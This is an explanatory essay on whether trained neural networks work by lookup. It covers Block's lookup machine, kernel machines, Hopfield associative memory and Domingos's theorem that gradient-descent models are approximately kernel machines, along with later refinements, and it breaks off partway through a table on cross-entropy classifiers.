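# Trained Networks as Kernel Machines and Associative Memories: What the Formal Results Show

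## What is meant by a lookup table, a kernel machine and an associative memory?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training uses examples to set these parameters, and the trained network then produces outputs for inputs that were not among the examples. Researchers disagree about how it does this. One view is that training leaves a general procedure in the parameters, something like a method for adding numbers or for making a verb agree with its subject. The opposing view, called the lookup reading, is that the network instead matches the input against stored training examples.

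Several mathematical results seem to support the view that trained networks work by lookup. One theorem rewrites a model trained in the standard way as a sum over its training examples. Another result shows that attention, a central operation in language models, has the form of recall from a memory. How much these results establish depends on what a kernel machine and an associative memory are, and on what "looking up" means, since the term covers more than one process.

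### A model with one parameter

Training is easiest to follow in a model with one parameter $w$, whose output is $f(x) = wx$. Suppose the training examples are two pairs of input and correct output, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones, and a common choice is half the sum of the squared errors. At $w = 0$ both outputs are 0, the errors are 2 and 4, and the loss is (4 + 16)/2 = 10.

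Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a computer works out the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and moves the parameters a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$w_{s+1} = w_s - \epsilon \nabla L(w_s)$$

The learning rate $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. For the two pairs above, the gradient is $5w - 10$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter starts at 0, moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches 2, where the loss is zero. Training a large language model involves essentially the same procedure with billions of parameters.

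Generalization is good performance on inputs outside the training set, and zero training loss does not guarantee it. With $w = 2$, the model returns 20 for the input 10, which is correct if the training pairs came from doubling. But the curve $y = 2^x$ also passes through (1, 2) and (2, 4), and if the pairs came from that curve, the correct answer is 1,024.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that does nothing except look things up. Because English has finitely many words, the set of sentence sequences that people could type in an hour is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers picks out every sequence that reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense, and records them all on tape. To keep the personality consistent, the team might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.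 When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C. The machine then finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The exchange continues in this way until the hour is up.

If the programmers have done their work properly, the machine has a sensible reply to anything. It would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Yet Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of every clever remark on the tape. Block was arguing against the behaviorist view that intelligence is simply the capacity to produce sensible replies, because the machine has that capacity without being intelligent. He concluded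 that whether behavior is intelligent depends in part on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

Block supports this step with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. The play is brilliant but is no evidence of Jones's talent. Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the same tape had come about by cosmic accident, with no programmers, because the problem is not copying as such but that the machine's processing is of the most elementary sort. Block grants that a machine built by people would show an intelligence of its own if it had general mechanisms for learning and problem solving. Nobody writes a neural network's replies in advance, so the argument applies to a trained network only if training leaves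 it with something like the tape. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes the inference and holds that the machine's linguistic behavior, not the nature of its processes, bears on its lack of intelligence.

Nobody could build the machine, since by Block's own rough figure an hour's conversation would require $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that logical possibility was enough, because the behaviorist view was a claim about the concept of intelligence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that even a table with one stored response for each possible 100-word conversation, over a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need $10^{400}$ entries. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), emphasizes that the resources such a table requires grow exponentially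 with the length of the conversation.

Even with billions or trillions of parameters, no actual language model can therefore be a complete table of conversations. The lookup reading has to refer to a smaller store of training examples, together with some way of answering when the input matches none of them exactly. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a lookup table as a list of inputs with their outputs, from which a system retrieves an answer instead of generating one. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so exact retrieval cannot give that product.

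A lookup device that retrieves approximate matches can handle some inputs that aren't in its list. Yetman gives the example of an English–French translator that stores *chat* for "cat" and *chaton* for "kitten", and indexes words by their pairs of adjacent letters. The new word "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator returns *chaton*, which is a fair answer. Which new inputs the device can handle depends on its measure of similarity.

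### Nearest neighbors and kernels

The nearest-neighbor method is the simplest form of approximate retrieval. It stores all the training pairs, measures the distance from a new input to each stored input, and returns the output paired with the closest one. A common variant finds the $k$ closest examples and returns either their most common output or the average of their outputs.

A kernel gives every stored example a score instead of singling out the closest. It is a symmetric, positive semi-definite function $k(x, x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are. Symmetry means that the order of the two inputs makes no difference. Positive semi-definiteness means that for any inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any real numbers $c_1, \dots, c_n$,

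$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j \, k(x_i, x_j) \ge 0.$$

Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008) explain in *Kernel methods in machine learning* that the functions meeting this condition are exactly those that can be written as a dot product $\langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle$, where $\Phi$ turns each input into a list of features, possibly an infinitely long one. A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Choosing a kernel therefore means choosing a set of features, usually without writing them down.

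Two kernels are enough for what follows. The linear kernel is the dot product of the inputs themselves, $k(x, x') = x \cdot x'$. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is its width. It gives identical inputs a score of 1 and falls almost to 0 within a few widths, which fits the everyday idea of similarity well. The linear kernel does not fit it at all: the numbers 10 and 2 score 20 together, while 2 scores only 4 with itself. Both functions are kernels, and any argument that moves from "the model compares inputs by a kernel" to "the model compares inputs by how close they are" has skipped a step.

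A kernel machine is a model whose output is a weighted sum of the kernel similarities between the input and the training examples, plus a constant:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i \, k(x, x_i) + b.$$

Training sets the weights $a_i$, one for each example, and the constant $b$. The version in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) also allows a function to be applied to the whole sum. In most applications, the researcher picks the kernel beforehand to suit the data (*Can neural networks extrapolate?*, 2022).

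The sum can arise without anyone deciding to store the examples and compare new inputs with them. Hofmann and colleagues set out the representer theorem, which applies when one searches all the functions that a kernel makes available for the one that best balances a low loss on the training data against a penalty on the function's size. Every solution has the form $\sum_i a_i k(x_i, x)$, even where the space of functions has infinitely many dimensions. The sum follows from this trade-off between fit and size. For suitable losses, many of the weights $a_i$ are zero, and the finished model does not need the corresponding examples.

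### Two pairs, two kernels

The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) show how much hangs on the kernel. Start with a weighted average of the two stored outputs, in which each output counts in proportion to the Gaussian similarity between its input and the new one:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i k(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j k(x, x_j)}$$

Nadaraya and Watson proposed this estimator independently in 1964, and *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) compares its weights with those of attention. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also describes it in terms of attention, with the new input as a query, each training input as a key, and each training output as that key's value. Once the width is fixed, there is nothing left to train. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) explains that "the information is in the data and not in the weights", which makes the estimator a clear case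 of lookup by similarity.

With a width of 1, the input 1.5 is equally far from both examples, so each gets half the weight and the average is 3. At input 10 both similarities are tiny, $e^{-40.5}$ for the example at 1 and $e^{-32}$ for the example at 2, but only their ratio matters after the division. The nearer example gets 99.98 percent of the weight, and the output is 3.9996. With a width of 10, the two examples get almost equal weight, and the output for the same input drops to about 3.04. Since the weights are positive and add up to one, the average stays between 2 and 4 at any width.

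Strictly, this average is not a kernel machine, because it divides by a total that changes with the query. A true Gaussian kernel machine, with the constant set to zero and weights that reproduce both training outputs, has $a_1 \approx -0.67$ and $a_2 \approx 4.41$. Its output at 1.5 is about 3.30. At 10, both similarities are nearly zero and are not rescaled, so the output is nearly zero too.

Now take the linear kernel with weights $a_1 = 0.4$ and $a_2 = 0.8$, which gradient descent builds up from $w = 0$. At input 10 the similarities are 10 and 20, so the output is $0.4 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 20 = 20$. The output at any input $x$ is $2x$. This is the one-parameter model from before, written as a comparison with its two training examples.

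| Method | Output at 1.5 | Output at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 2 or 4 (a tie) | 4 |
| Gaussian-weighted average, width 1 | 3 | 3.9996 |
| Gaussian kernel machine, width 1, no constant | 3.30 | 0 |
| Linear kernel machine | 3 | 20 |

The methods roughly agree between the examples. Far from the examples, they give 4, 0 and 20 on the same data. The last two values come from the same formula with different kernels, so the choice of kernel determines how far a kernel machine extrapolates. The extrapolation may still be wrong, since the pairs could have come from $2^x$.

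### Associative memory

An associative memory is a system that returns a stored pattern, or a blend of them, in response to a partial or noisy cue. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, illustrated the idea with a bibliography entry for a 1941 article by Kramers and Wannier. An associative memory can retrieve the whole entry from one author's name and the year, whereas an ordinary computer memory needs the entry's address. An ideal associative memory retrieves it even if the name begins with the wrong letter. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, define associative memory by these two properties, retrieval by content and correction of errors.

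In Hopfield's network, the cue sets the starting state of a set of on-off units. Each unit then switches on or off according to the signals it receives from the others, and this repeats until no unit changes. The state settles because the network's energy function can only decrease. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) contrasts this settling with ordinary recurrent networks, which process a sequence of inputs and learn how the sequence changes over time.

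Hopfield's network stores all its patterns in the same connections, and storing a new pattern adds a small amount to connections throughout the network. The network can also settle into states that nobody stored. Hopfield ran simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, starting from random states. About 85 percent of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, with every unit reversed. Another 10 percent ended in stable states of no obvious meaning, and the rest ended close to a stored pattern. Krotov and colleagues note that when a network's memories come from training, each memory is a single training item in some settings, while in others the learning process consolidates many items into memories that match none of them in particular. Showing that a network is an associative memory therefore doesn't show that it has kept its training examples.

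### Four claims within the lookup reading

The lookup reading can contain four claims:

- The model stores its training examples individually.
- An answer depends on a few examples, the ones most similar to the input.
- Performance fails on inputs far from any example.
- The model computes no reusable procedure, that is, no method that would serve just as well for cases outside the training set.

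Block's tape fits all four, which may be why people tend to accept or reject them together. They are logically separate, so a formal result may support one without supporting the others.

Individual storage should mean at least that each example can be recovered. The Gaussian average meets this condition because it consists of the two pairs and a width. The linear model is a kernel machine over its training examples, but they cannot be recovered from its single parameter, which would also be 2 if the pairs had been (3, 6) and (5, 10). Hopfield's network is an intermediate case, since its patterns overlap in the connections but can still be recovered individually if there are not too many. Domingos describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data", but he places deep networks nearer to Hopfield's network. He treats the weights as a superposition of the training examples,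 and the storage they need does not grow with the number of examples. Superposition alone does not determine how much of any one example is preserved. Networks certainly can memorize, however. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point to experiments in which networks learned the assigned answers for data with random labels, where there was no principle to find.

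At input 10, the Gaussian average does depend on a few similar examples, since one pair supplies nearly the whole answer. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* presents it as an advantage of Gaussian kernel methods that the closest samples are responsible for the response. With the linear kernel, both examples contribute, 4 from one and 16 from the other. But the weights 2 and 0 give the same function, and so do 0 and 1, so the model's behavior doesn't determine how much each example contributes. Crediting the answer to particular examples requires knowing how training arrived at the weights as well as what the finished model does.

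Domingos argues from the kernel form that a deep network's performance can fall off quickly away from the nearest training example, because kernel estimators in high-dimensional spaces behave that way. This claim has the most direct consequences for users, but the linear machine shows that it does not follow from the kernel form alone. The kernel must also decrease with distance, which has to be established for each model.

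An experiment with a trained network also gave a result that is hard to reconcile with an exact lookup table. Yetman cites work in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules. They then retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree and tested it on ordinary games, many of which included positions absent from its training data. It proposed legal moves 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent before. The result is weaker evidence against approximate retrieval, since a new position may still be close to old ones by whatever measure of similarity the network has learned.

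The claim that no reusable procedure is at work is the hardest to test. The linear machine doubles any number, but the same function can also be described as comparing the number with 1 and 2 and adding up weighted scores. Yetman similarly argues that approximate retrieval is compatible with the view that language models process internal representations, because the categories into which a system sorts new inputs themselves represent what those inputs have in common. Millière and Buckner propose treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, to be kept until evidence rules it out. They conclude that language models are more than such a machine because they can blend patterns from their training text into something new, as well as reproduce long stretches of it.

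Test scores alone cannot establish whether a system is a lookup table. A table of doubles up to 12 and a program that doubles its input give the same answer for every input in the table. Inputs above 12 would distinguish them, but Block's machine is designed so that no conversation within its one-hour limit can reveal that it is a lookup table. Identifying it as one requires examining how it produces its replies.

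## What does the theorem that gradient descent yields kernel machines prove?

In 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published a theorem about models trained by gradient descent. As the learning rate shrinks to zero, such a model's output for any input approaches its output before training plus a weighted sum of similarities between that input and the training examples. The theorem covers any architecture whose output varies smoothly with its parameters. Domingos took it to mean that deep networks memorize their data and use it directly for prediction. The proof uses little more than the chain rule from calculus, and it shows what "similarity" means here.

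### The derivation

Write $f(x; w)$ for the model's output at input $x$, where $w$ is the whole list of parameters. There are $m$ training pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and the loss has one term for each:

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big).$$

The function $\ell$ measures the error on a single example.

Gradient descent moves the parameters by $-\epsilon \nabla L(w)$ at each step. If a step of size $\epsilon$ counts as an amount $\epsilon$ of training time, the parameters travel at a speed of $-\nabla L(w)$. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the jumps merge into a smooth curve, which mathematicians call gradient flow:

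$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w).$$

Now choose any input $x$, the query, which need not be in the training set. Its output changes during training only because the parameters change. The chain rule adds up the effects of all the parameters, multiplying the speed of each by the output's sensitivity to it:

$$\frac{df(x; w)}{dt} = \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x; w)}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{dw_j}{dt} = -\nabla f(x; w) \cdot \nabla L(w).$$

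Here $\nabla f(x; w)$ is the list of sensitivities at the query, with one entry per parameter.

The training examples enter through $\nabla L$. Because the loss is a sum over examples, its gradient is too, and a second use of the chain rule gives $\nabla L(w) = \sum_i \ell'_i \, \nabla f(x_i; w)$. The factor $\ell'_i$ is the rate at which the loss on example $i$ changes as the model's output for that example rises. For half the squared error, it is simply the output minus the correct answer. Substituting this sum into the previous line gives

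$$\frac{df(x; w)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell'_i(t)\, K_t(x, x_i), \qquad K_t(x, x_i) = \nabla f(x; w(t)) \cdot \nabla f(x_i; w(t)).$$

$K_t$ is the tangent kernel, the dot product of the gradients of the model's output with respect to its parameters, taken at two inputs at time $t$ in training. The kernel is large and positive when a small parameter change that raises the output for one input also tends to raise it for the other. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* notes that the time derivative of the network's output is exactly a kernel machine.

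Adding up the changes from the start of training to time $T$ gives the output itself:

$$f(x; w(T)) = f(x; w(0)) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt.$$

Each integral is one training example's contribution. An example contributes a lot if the model was getting it wrong while the example's tangent kernel with the query was large.

The last step gives this sum the shape of a kernel machine. Domingos defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel added up over training, then multiplies and divides each integral by it:

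$$K^{\text{path}}(x, x_i) = \int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\,dt, \qquad a_i = -\frac{\int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\, K_t(x, x_i)\,dt}{\int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\,dt}.$$

The result is $f(x; w(T)) = \sum_i a_i K^{\text{path}}(x, x_i) + b$, where $b$ is the output of the untrained model. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) proves that the path kernel is a valid kernel, since a sum of kernels is also a kernel. Unlike in a typical kernel machine, however, the coefficients $a_i$ depend on the query $x$, and *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) notes that this can make the model much more complex than a typical one.

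The division can also fail because the path kernel can be zero. Suppose the tangent kernel between a query and an example is 1 for one unit of time and −1 for the next, while $\ell'_i$ is −2 and then −1. The example contributes 2 − 1 = 1 to the output, but the path kernel is 1 − 1 = 0, so multiplying it by a coefficient cannot give 1. The integral formula still holds.

### A case with one training example

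A simple example is the model $f(x) = w^2 x$ with a single training pair, (1, 2), and half the squared error as the loss. Training starts at $w = 0.5$, where the output is 0.25 at input 1 and 0.75 at input 3. As training continues, $w^2$ approaches 2, so the output approaches the target of 2 at input 1 and 6 at input 3. In the theorem's formula, the whole increase of 5.25 at input 3 comes from the one training example.

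The sensitivity of the output to $w$ is $2wx$, so the tangent kernel is $K_t(x, x') = 4w^2 x x'$. For the training input paired with itself, it grows from 1 to 8 during training. For the query 3 paired with the training input, it grows from 3 to 24. Since $\ell'$ is $w^2 - 2$, the output at 3 changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(3)}{dt} = -(w^2 - 2) \times 12w^2 = 12w^2(2 - w^2).$$

Under gradient flow, $w^2$ changes at the rate $4w^2(2 - w^2)$, which is one third of the integrand. The integral is therefore three times the total change in $w^2$, or 3 × (2 − 0.25) = 5.25.

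Splitting this integral into a coefficient and a path kernel gives different numbers depending on when training stops:

| Training time | Path kernel between 3 and 1 | Coefficient | Product | Output at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 0.746 | 4.57 | 5.32 |
| 1 | 17.77 | 0.295 | 5.24 | 5.99 |
| 2 | 41.76 | 0.126 | 5.25 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 233.76 | 0.022 | 5.25 | 6.00 |

After time 2 the model hardly changes, but the path kernel keeps growing because the tangent kernel stays near 24 even when there is no error left to correct. The coefficient shrinks as the path kernel grows, and an example's contribution is the product of the two. A large path kernel therefore doesn't mean that the example contributed much.

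### Finite steps and practical optimizers

Real training takes steps of finite size, so the formula is only approximate. In the example above, the tangent kernel formula gives a rise of 0.525 in the output at 3 after a first step with a learning rate of 0.1, but the actual rise is 0.617. With a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted rise is 0.0525 and the actual rise is 0.0534. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* proves that, under a smoothness condition on the loss, the total discrepancy is of the order of the sum of the squared learning rates. A linear model such as $wx$ has no discrepancy because its tangent kernel never changes.

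*Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives the next term in the approximation, a correction for finite steps that is proportional to the learning rate. The correction is also a sum over training examples, but it measures similarity with a modified dot product that gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply.

Practitioners also rarely compute the gradient on the whole training set. They use random batches of examples, and optimizers such as Adam, which keeps a running record of past gradients and adjusts the step for each parameter. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) proves versions of the theorem for four such methods. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into later ones, an example's error keeps affecting the output in later steps,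 and the effect fades exponentially. The same is true of Adam, and its similarity measure gives less weight to parameters whose past gradients were large.

These versions describe the output averaged over the random choice of batches, with an error on the order of the learning rate, or of its square root for Adam. They also require smooth functions inside the network. ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and has a kink at zero, meets this requirement only piecewise. Despite these restrictions, the sum over examples doesn't seem to depend on the idealized setting in which Domingos derived it.

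### The perceptron precedent

For one simple network the result is much older. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, answers yes or no according to the sign of $w \cdot x$. Whenever it gets a training example wrong, its learning rule adds the input to the weights if the right answer was yes and subtracts it if the right answer was no. Starting from zero, the weights after training are $\sum_i c_i y_i x_i$, where $y_i$ is +1 or −1 and $c_i$ counts the mistakes on example $i$. The score for a new input is then

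$$w \cdot x = \sum_i c_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x),$$

which is a kernel machine with the linear kernel.

Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964) proved in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition* that the perceptron's operation is a case of their method, in which a "potential function" serves as the kernel. Their proofs that learning finishes in a finite number of steps therefore also apply to the perceptron. Domingos's lecture slides, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, present the 2020 theorem as a generalization of the 1964 result.

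A perceptron's weights are a sum of its training inputs, and its kernel stays fixed during training. The generalization to deep networks loses both properties, because it replaces each input with a list of how sensitive the network's output is to each weight, and these sensitivities change as the network learns.

### Are the weights a superposition of the training examples?

The theorem applies at every moment of training and to any set of labels. A network that has fitted random labels, which it can only have memorized, has the same kernel-machine form as one that has learned to add, so the form alone can't be evidence of memorization. In *Uncovering secrets of the “black box”*, an interview with the University of Washington's Allen School, Domingos nevertheless concluded from the theorem that "all gradient descent does is memorize the training examples" and compare new examples with them.

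The claim that the weights are a superposition of the training examples has the firmest basis. Integrating gradient flow directly gives

$$w(T) = w(0) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\, \nabla f(x_i; w(t))\,dt,$$

so the total change in the weights is a sum with one term per example. Each term consists of the model's sensitivities at that example, scaled by its error and added up over training.

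In the interview, Domingos explains the advantage with arithmetic. To compute 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9, it is quicker to store the sum 5 + 7 + 9 = 21 and multiply it once by 3. Similarly, a network needs only one pass to process a new image, whereas a machine that stored a million images would have to compare the new one with each of them.

The shortcut in the analogy works because the 3 is the same in every term. In a network, the query's sensitivities change during training, and the theorem pairs them with each example's sensitivities at the same moment. The final weights do not preserve these pairings. In the $w^2x$ model, training moves $w$ by about 0.914, while the sensitivity of the output at 3 rises from 3 to about 8.49. Multiplying the weight change by the starting sensitivity gives 2.74, and using the final sensitivity gives 7.76, but the output actually changes by 5.25.

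The trained model gets 6 by multiplying 2 by 3, without comparing 3 with the training input 1. Someone makes that comparison when reconstructing how training produced the output, which requires a record of the path the parameters took. The theorem gives an exact account of how training produced an output, but it doesn't show what the finished network computes.

### Does deep learning discover representations?

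Domingos argued that the theorem casts doubt on researchers' common view that deep learning succeeds because it discovers useful representations of the data, while older methods relied on features that people designed. In his account, deep networks also use predefined features, and gradient descent only selects among them. These features are the gradients of a function that the architecture fixes.

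The proof shows that the similarity measure consists of gradients, but not that the measure stays the same, since the gradients depend on the current parameters. The $w^2x$ model has just one parameter, so only the scale of its tangent kernel changes. In larger networks, the pattern of similarities can change as well.

Guo and colleagues tracked this in a network that learned to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points inside a slightly smaller disk. They found the 100 training examples nearest to each of several chosen points. The nearest examples by ordinary distance were a mixture of both classes, but most of the nearest by the tangent kernel came to share the chosen point's class as training went on. Similarities between photographs and between handwritten digits changed in the same way. They were mixed across classes before training, and afterward they were high within each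 class and close to zero between classes.

Feature learning, in the sense of a change in what the model treats as similar, happens inside the quantity that the theorem calls a kernel. It is absent in idealized networks whose kernel stays fixed, which are the subject of *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*.

Domingos could correctly reply that the architecture still determines which gradients are possible, but it also determines every function the network could ever compute. By that standard, no model with a fixed set of parameters could discover anything. The interview itself lists as an advantage of deep networks that they "can bring distant examples together into the same region", which is close to what other researchers mean by learning a representation.

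### Should networks fail far from their data?

Domingos's argument about brittleness, the loss of accuracy far from the training data, works only if the kernel decreases with distance between inputs. But the proof never uses this distance, and Domingos notes that inputs far apart can be close in gradient space, which undermines the inference. His example is a sine wave, whose maxima are all close in gradient space however far apart they lie.

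The tangent kernel can be larger between distant inputs than between nearby ones, as a small example shows. Suppose the model $f(x) = a \sin(\omega x)$, with both parameters starting at 1, is trained on the single pair $(\pi/2, 3)$. At $\pi/2$, the derivative of the output is 1 with respect to $a$ and 0 with respect to $\omega$, so training raises $a$ to 3 and does not change $\omega$. The derivatives are the same at a maximum one hundred periods away, so the output there also rises to 3. At $x = \pi$, about 1.57 from the training input, the tangent kernel between the two inputs is zero and the output does not change.

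Inputs can also be very close together but far apart in gradient space. Guo and colleagues found this for inputs on either side of a jump when they trained a network on a square wave. This may be related to another kind of brittleness that Domingos mentions in the interview, where a tiny change to a picture of a car makes a network label it an ostrich. The theorem is consistent with such failures but doesn't predict them.

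Networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and the tangent kernel can help explain why. Guo and colleagues trained a network with six hidden units on the line $y = 2x + 1$, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. Each unit outputs zero until the input passes a threshold. In one run they set one unit's threshold at 2, just outside the training range, so the unit output zero on every training example and gradient descent never adjusted it. Beyond 2, the unit switches on and adds an untrained contribution to the network's output. The error on test inputs stayed higher than in a run where all six thresholds started at 1. The extra error came from a parameter that had no effect on the network's output for any training example, and a query can be far from the training data without involving such a parameter.

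*Can neural networks extrapolate?* describes networks trained in conditions close to those of the original theorem. The inputs were rows of 64 positions containing two ones, and the task was to determine whether the middle position lay between them. Looking up the nearest training input does not solve this task, because inputs at the same distance can have different answers. After training by plain gradient descent on 1,024 examples, the network classified all 2,016 possible inputs correctly. When the rows contained more than two ones, networks trained in the same way lost accuracy outside the training set, but switching to Adam fixed this.

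The paper nevertheless supports Domingos's view overall, and the abstract of the 2023 journal version of *Can neural networks extrapolate?* reports that the particular networks it tested showed no ability to extrapolate beyond the training domain on more complex tasks. But a sum over training examples describes both the network that solved the two-ones task and the networks that failed with more ones, so the sum cannot explain why one succeeded and the others failed.

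## Is the resulting model a kernel machine in the ordinary sense?

Once an ordinary kernel machine has been trained, its output for a new query can be computed from the training inputs, the kernel, one weight per example and a constant, without a record of how training went. Domingos's formula has a similar form but does not meet this standard, as he partly acknowledges in a remark in the 2020 paper. Later papers have fixed most of the defects, though each fix has drawbacks.

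### Weights that change with the query

Domingos concedes that both the coefficients $a_i$ and the constant $b$ depend on the query. The constant is the output of the untrained, randomly initialized network, which varies with the input. Each coefficient is an average of the factor $-\ell'_i$ over training, weighted at each moment by the tangent kernel between example $i$ and the query. The kernel values depend on the query, so the average does too.

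Suppose training has two stages, each lasting one unit of time, and for one example $-\ell'_i$ is 2 in the first stage and 1 in the second. Two queries, A and B, compare with this example as follows:

| Query | Tangent kernel, stage 1 | Tangent kernel, stage 2 | Path kernel | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.75 | 7 |

The path kernel gives the example the same similarity, 4, to both queries. An ordinary kernel machine would multiply this by one fixed weight and get the same contribution twice, but the actual contributions are 5 and 7. Reproducing the network also requires knowing when in training each similarity arose. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual definition, in which the coefficients do not depend on the query and $b$ is a constant. Without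 that requirement, almost any function could be written as a kernel machine.

Domingos also gives a version in which every coefficient is −1 and the error moves inside the integral, making $\int \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x, x_i)\,dt$ the measure of similarity. In the example above, this measure is −5 for A and −7 for B, which gives the correct contributions. But a kernel has to be symmetric, and swapping the two inputs changes this measure because it includes the error on the training example and not the error on the query. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* uses a variant with the absolute value of the error, for losses whose derivative keeps the same sign throughout training. Bell and colleagues reject that variant because it isn't symmetric either.

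### One kernel machine per step

The coefficients depend on the query because they compress a whole training run into one number per example. Within a single step of gradient descent, each example has only the error from the start of the step, so no compression is needed. Bell and colleagues therefore keep the steps separate.

They also get rid of the approximation that finite steps cause. During step $s$ the parameters move in a straight line from $w_s$ to $w_{s+1}$. The direction of the line depends only on the training gradients at its start, but the query's gradient changes along the way, so Bell and colleagues average it over the line:

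$$f(x; w_{s+1}) - f(x; w_s) = -\epsilon \sum_i \ell'_i(s)\; \bar g_s(x) \cdot \nabla f(x_i; w_s), \qquad \bar g_s(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x;\, w_s + t(w_{s+1} - w_s)\big)\,dt.$$

This is exact for steps of any size. In the model $f(x) = w^2x$ with the training pair (1, 2), a first step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes $w$ from 0.5 to 0.675. The tangent kernel predicted a rise of 0.525 at input 3, which was too low. The gradient at input 3 increases from 3 to 4.05 during the step, with an average of 3.525. Multiplying this average by the learning rate, the error of 1.75 and the training gradient of 1 gives the actual rise of 0.617.

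Adding up the steps expresses the trained network as a sum of kernel machines, one for each step. The weight of example $i$ in machine $s$ is $-\epsilon\,\ell'_i(s)$, which does not depend on the query. Bell and colleagues call the similarity measure the exact path kernel.

They tested the formula on a small network that sorted points in 100 dimensions into three clusters. The sum matched the network's outputs to within the computer's rounding error. They also tested it on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, where the result depended heavily on how many points they used to compute the average along each training step. Using one point per step, which amounts to the earlier path kernels, did not match the network accurately, so they used 200. Computing the sum took far more work than running the network, because they had to save the network's weights at every training step and compute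 the gradient of every training example at each set of saved weights.

The exact path kernel also has a symmetry problem, because it averages the query's gradient over the step but takes the example's gradient at the start. Bell and colleagues solve this by giving every possible input a training copy and a test copy. The training copy's features are the gradient at the start of the step, and the test copy's features are the gradient as it changes along the line. A dot product of these features is symmetric and positive semi-definite, so it is formally a kernel. But in the step above, the dot product of input 1's training copy with itself is 1, while its dot product with the test copy of the same input is 1.175. The same method would turn a dot product between any two different sets of features into a kernel, so passing the formal test this way means little. The discrepancy shrinks in proportion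 to the learning rate, and it may be negligible when the steps are small.

### From many machines to one

Write $a_{i,s}$ for the weight of example $i$ at step $s$ and $K_s$ for that step's kernel. If the weight is the same at every step, it can come out of the sum over steps:

$$\sum_s a_{i,s}\,K_s(x, x_i) = a_i \sum_s K_s(x, x_i).$$

A sum of kernels is a kernel, so the many kernel machines reduce to one. Bell and colleagues show that this reduction holds for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, if one defines the network's output in a particular way.

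A classifier computes a score for each class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the softmax and logarithm form the network's last layer, the outputs are log-probabilities and the loss is minus the one for the correct class. The derivative of the loss with respect to these outputs is then −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others throughout training. If the softmax and logarithm are part of the loss instead, the derivative changes as the network learns and the reduction fails. Domingos took the probability $p$ as the output, so the derivative is $-1/p$, which also changes during training.

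A classifier with one parameter, $w$, illustrates the effect of the choice. For an input $x$, its score for class A is $wx$, and the probability of class A is $1/(1+e^{-wx})$. The only training example is $x = 1$, which belongs to class A. Training starts at $w = 0$ and gradually raises $w$.

| Quantity counted as the output | Factor $-\ell'$ at $w=0$ | Factor at $w=2$ | Tangent kernel of 1 with itself at $w=0$ | Tangent kernel at $w=2$ |
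|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.119 | 1 | 1 |
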